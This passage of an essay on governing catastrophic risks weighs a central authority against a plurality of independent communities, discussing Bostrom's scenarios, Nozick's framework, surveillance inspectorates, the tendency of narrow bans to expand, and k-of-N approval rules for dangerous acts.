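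A central authority could also make the mistake that its supporters hope it will prevent. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new type of hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky this calculation was wrong, and not the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Coordination does not protect against an error that everyone shares, because a united world would go ahead too. Independent communities with their own scientists have a better chance of spotting the error in time.

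A defender of control can answer that scientists need independence to criticise a plan, but do not need the power to carry it out. A world authority could pay rival laboratories to look for flaws in its reasoning and remain the only body allowed to approve a dangerous test. Rivalry also causes mistakes. Bostrom imagines that wartime calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The Americans might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first, whereas an authority with no rival could have waited.

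This answer is strong as long as the authority tolerates its critics. It does little to address the fear of tyranny, since a tyrant would silence the rival laboratories first. The defender must then argue that survivors of a tyranny can hope to overthrow it, which may not be true if AI can make a regime permanent.

Variety among communities also limits the damage from ordinary disasters, such as a crop failure or a foolish economic policy, but it doesn't help with accidents that reach everyone. It may therefore make sense to let communities differ about farming and economic policy but not about engineered pathogens.

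### Different values and a shared ban

A community that forbids alcohol and one that forbids private property can both agree that nobody should build a pathogen capable of killing everyone. Nozick distinguishes people who would force their utopia on everyone, people who hope only to persuade everyone, and people who only want their own kind of community to exist. Only the first group has reason to oppose his framework. The same is largely true of a ban on catastrophic weapons, because it takes little from people who never meant to threaten their neighbours.

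Defenders of control can reply that agreement among nearly all communities is not enough if a single one can cause the disaster. They can also reply that communities cannot always separate their values from what they are able to do. A ban on certain experiments would matter little to a farming commune but a great deal to a community founded on free scientific inquiry. A community formed to escape surveillance would find inspections hardest to accept.

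Recent writing about plural futures after advanced AI has focused on other threats. Ramsahoye worries that one culture will use AI to absorb all the others, or that communities will protect themselves from this by closing their borders and trapping their members. He proposes a democratic world federation that would keep people free to move while containing cultures that try to take over. If defences against such cultures proved too weak, he thinks the federation would have to exclude or even eliminate those cultures.

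Ramsahoye's federation addresses the conflict between pluralism and control, but not the danger that one community causes a catastrophe by accident. A peaceful community with open borders and no wish to convert anybody would meet the federation's requirements, yet it could still release a pathogen. His co-author Aaron Aggarwal writes that barriers strong enough to keep harmful influences out also tend to lock people in, and this dilemma applies to pathogens too. A community that sealed itself off against infection would shut out inspectors as well as visitors, and could prevent its own members from leaving.

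*Beyond Existential Risk* also imagines different groups controlling different parts of space. It suggests that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of territory might last indefinitely. That would protect pluralism against conquest. But the essay does not discuss what would happen if one group could set off something that no defence can stop, a possibility raised in the earlier discussion of star settlements.

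### Whether a narrow ban stays narrow

A ban can forbid very little and still require inspectors to see a great deal. Aircraft for an aerosol release would probably be visible from outside a community's borders, but to enforce a ban on certain pathogens, inspectors would have to visit laboratories and check the records of companies that make DNA. If anyone could build a bomb from a battery and some glass, enforcing a ban on that one weapon would take a police state that watched every home.

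A ban is likely to expand beyond the weapon itself. Stopping a weapon early is safer, so inspectors will want to control the tools and training that lead to it. Biologists already disagree about whether to permit mirror ribosomes, which could be a step toward mirror life. If the danger lies in knowledge, enforcement means restricting what people may teach and publish. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons, a government tries to close every university physics department without being able to explain why.

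Bostrom observes that a worldwide surveillance system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That benefit gives every government a motive to use the system for more than preventing catastrophes. Ramsahoye would allow a federation to use targeted, non-violent measures to dismantle regimes that prevent their members from leaving. Inspectors who enter a closed community to examine a laboratory will see how its people live, and a federation responsible for both preventing catastrophes and protecting the freedom to leave could hardly ignore their reports. Communities with something to hide would then have a reason to keep all inspectors out, which would make the ban on pathogens harder to enforce.

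A dangerous recipe might spread within days of its discovery, and nobody could build a surveillance system that quickly. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this may make oppression more likely, because the system would be hard to dismantle and people who would misuse it could gain control of it. The communities would have to trust both its current controllers and everyone who might control it later.

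Nielsen shares the unease about surveillance but asks whether people could design a system with very strong guarantees that it could detect preparations for a catastrophe while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He is encouraged that most existing systems operate with little outside oversight, because this suggests that obvious improvements remain untried. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American National Security Agency seem to have done with all they know about people. But this is weak evidence about a world inspectorate, which might face none of the courts, competitors and foreign governments that limit those organisations. Nielsen offers no design, and worries that technical solutions in general give power to the people who build them.

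Some rules could slow a ban's growth. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major international treaties expire unless their members renew them. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, communities would have to pay for the serious disadvantages that a ban imposes on others, so they would stop extending it once the added security was worth less to them than the payments. They would pay far more to prevent extinction than to suppress a harmless practice they dislike. The principle depends on accurate estimates of danger, however, and an inspectorate that wants a larger budget has a motive to exaggerate them.

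A defender of control would say that these worries are a reason to write the rules carefully. A ban too weak to work is a poor compromise, because communities give up some freedom and remain almost as exposed as before, as in the last row of the table above. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open how much an inspectorate tends to expand. Thought experiments cannot settle that factual question. A study of how the powers of existing inspectorates, such as those that monitor nuclear material, have changed over the decades would be better evidence.

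### What a shared vote leaves to each community

A rule that requires *k* of *N* approvals for a dangerous act takes away each community's power to act alone, but it also strengthens self-government by giving each community a say over what the others do to it.

Suppose that each of twenty communities independently has a 20% chance of favouring an aerosol release. If any one of them may act, a community that opposes the release gets its way only when the other nineteen also oppose it, which happens 1.4% of the time. If a release requires eleven approvals, an opponent gets its way more than 99.9% of the time, while a supporter almost never does. On average, a community gets the outcome it wants 21% of the time without the rule and 80% of the time with it. The gain is smaller, from 50% to 59%, when each community is equally likely to favour or oppose the release. Communities can therefore have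 more control over matters that affect them all if they give up the right to act alone.

This defence applies only to acts whose effects nobody can escape. If the twenty communities also voted on how each should run its schools, each would lose control of something that had been its own business. It therefore matters a great deal which subjects are on the list and who may add to it. If eleven communities can add any subject they like, the other nine govern themselves only as long as the eleven allow it. If additions require unanimity, one reckless community can keep a new danger off the list. One compromise would let a simple majority add a subject for two years, after which it would lapse unless three quarters voted to keep it. A majority could still abuse this rule, but only for two years unless it won wider support.

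The communities could apply the same rule to enforcement, so that the central authority could use force against one of them only if *k* others agree. Whether the authority would obey depends on who controls the force. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would be enough to prevent devastation, but such a power could ignore any vote. If the communities supply the inspectors and soldiers themselves, they can withdraw them from an authority that exceeds its mandate, but they may be too slow or divided to stop a powerful member that breaks the ban.
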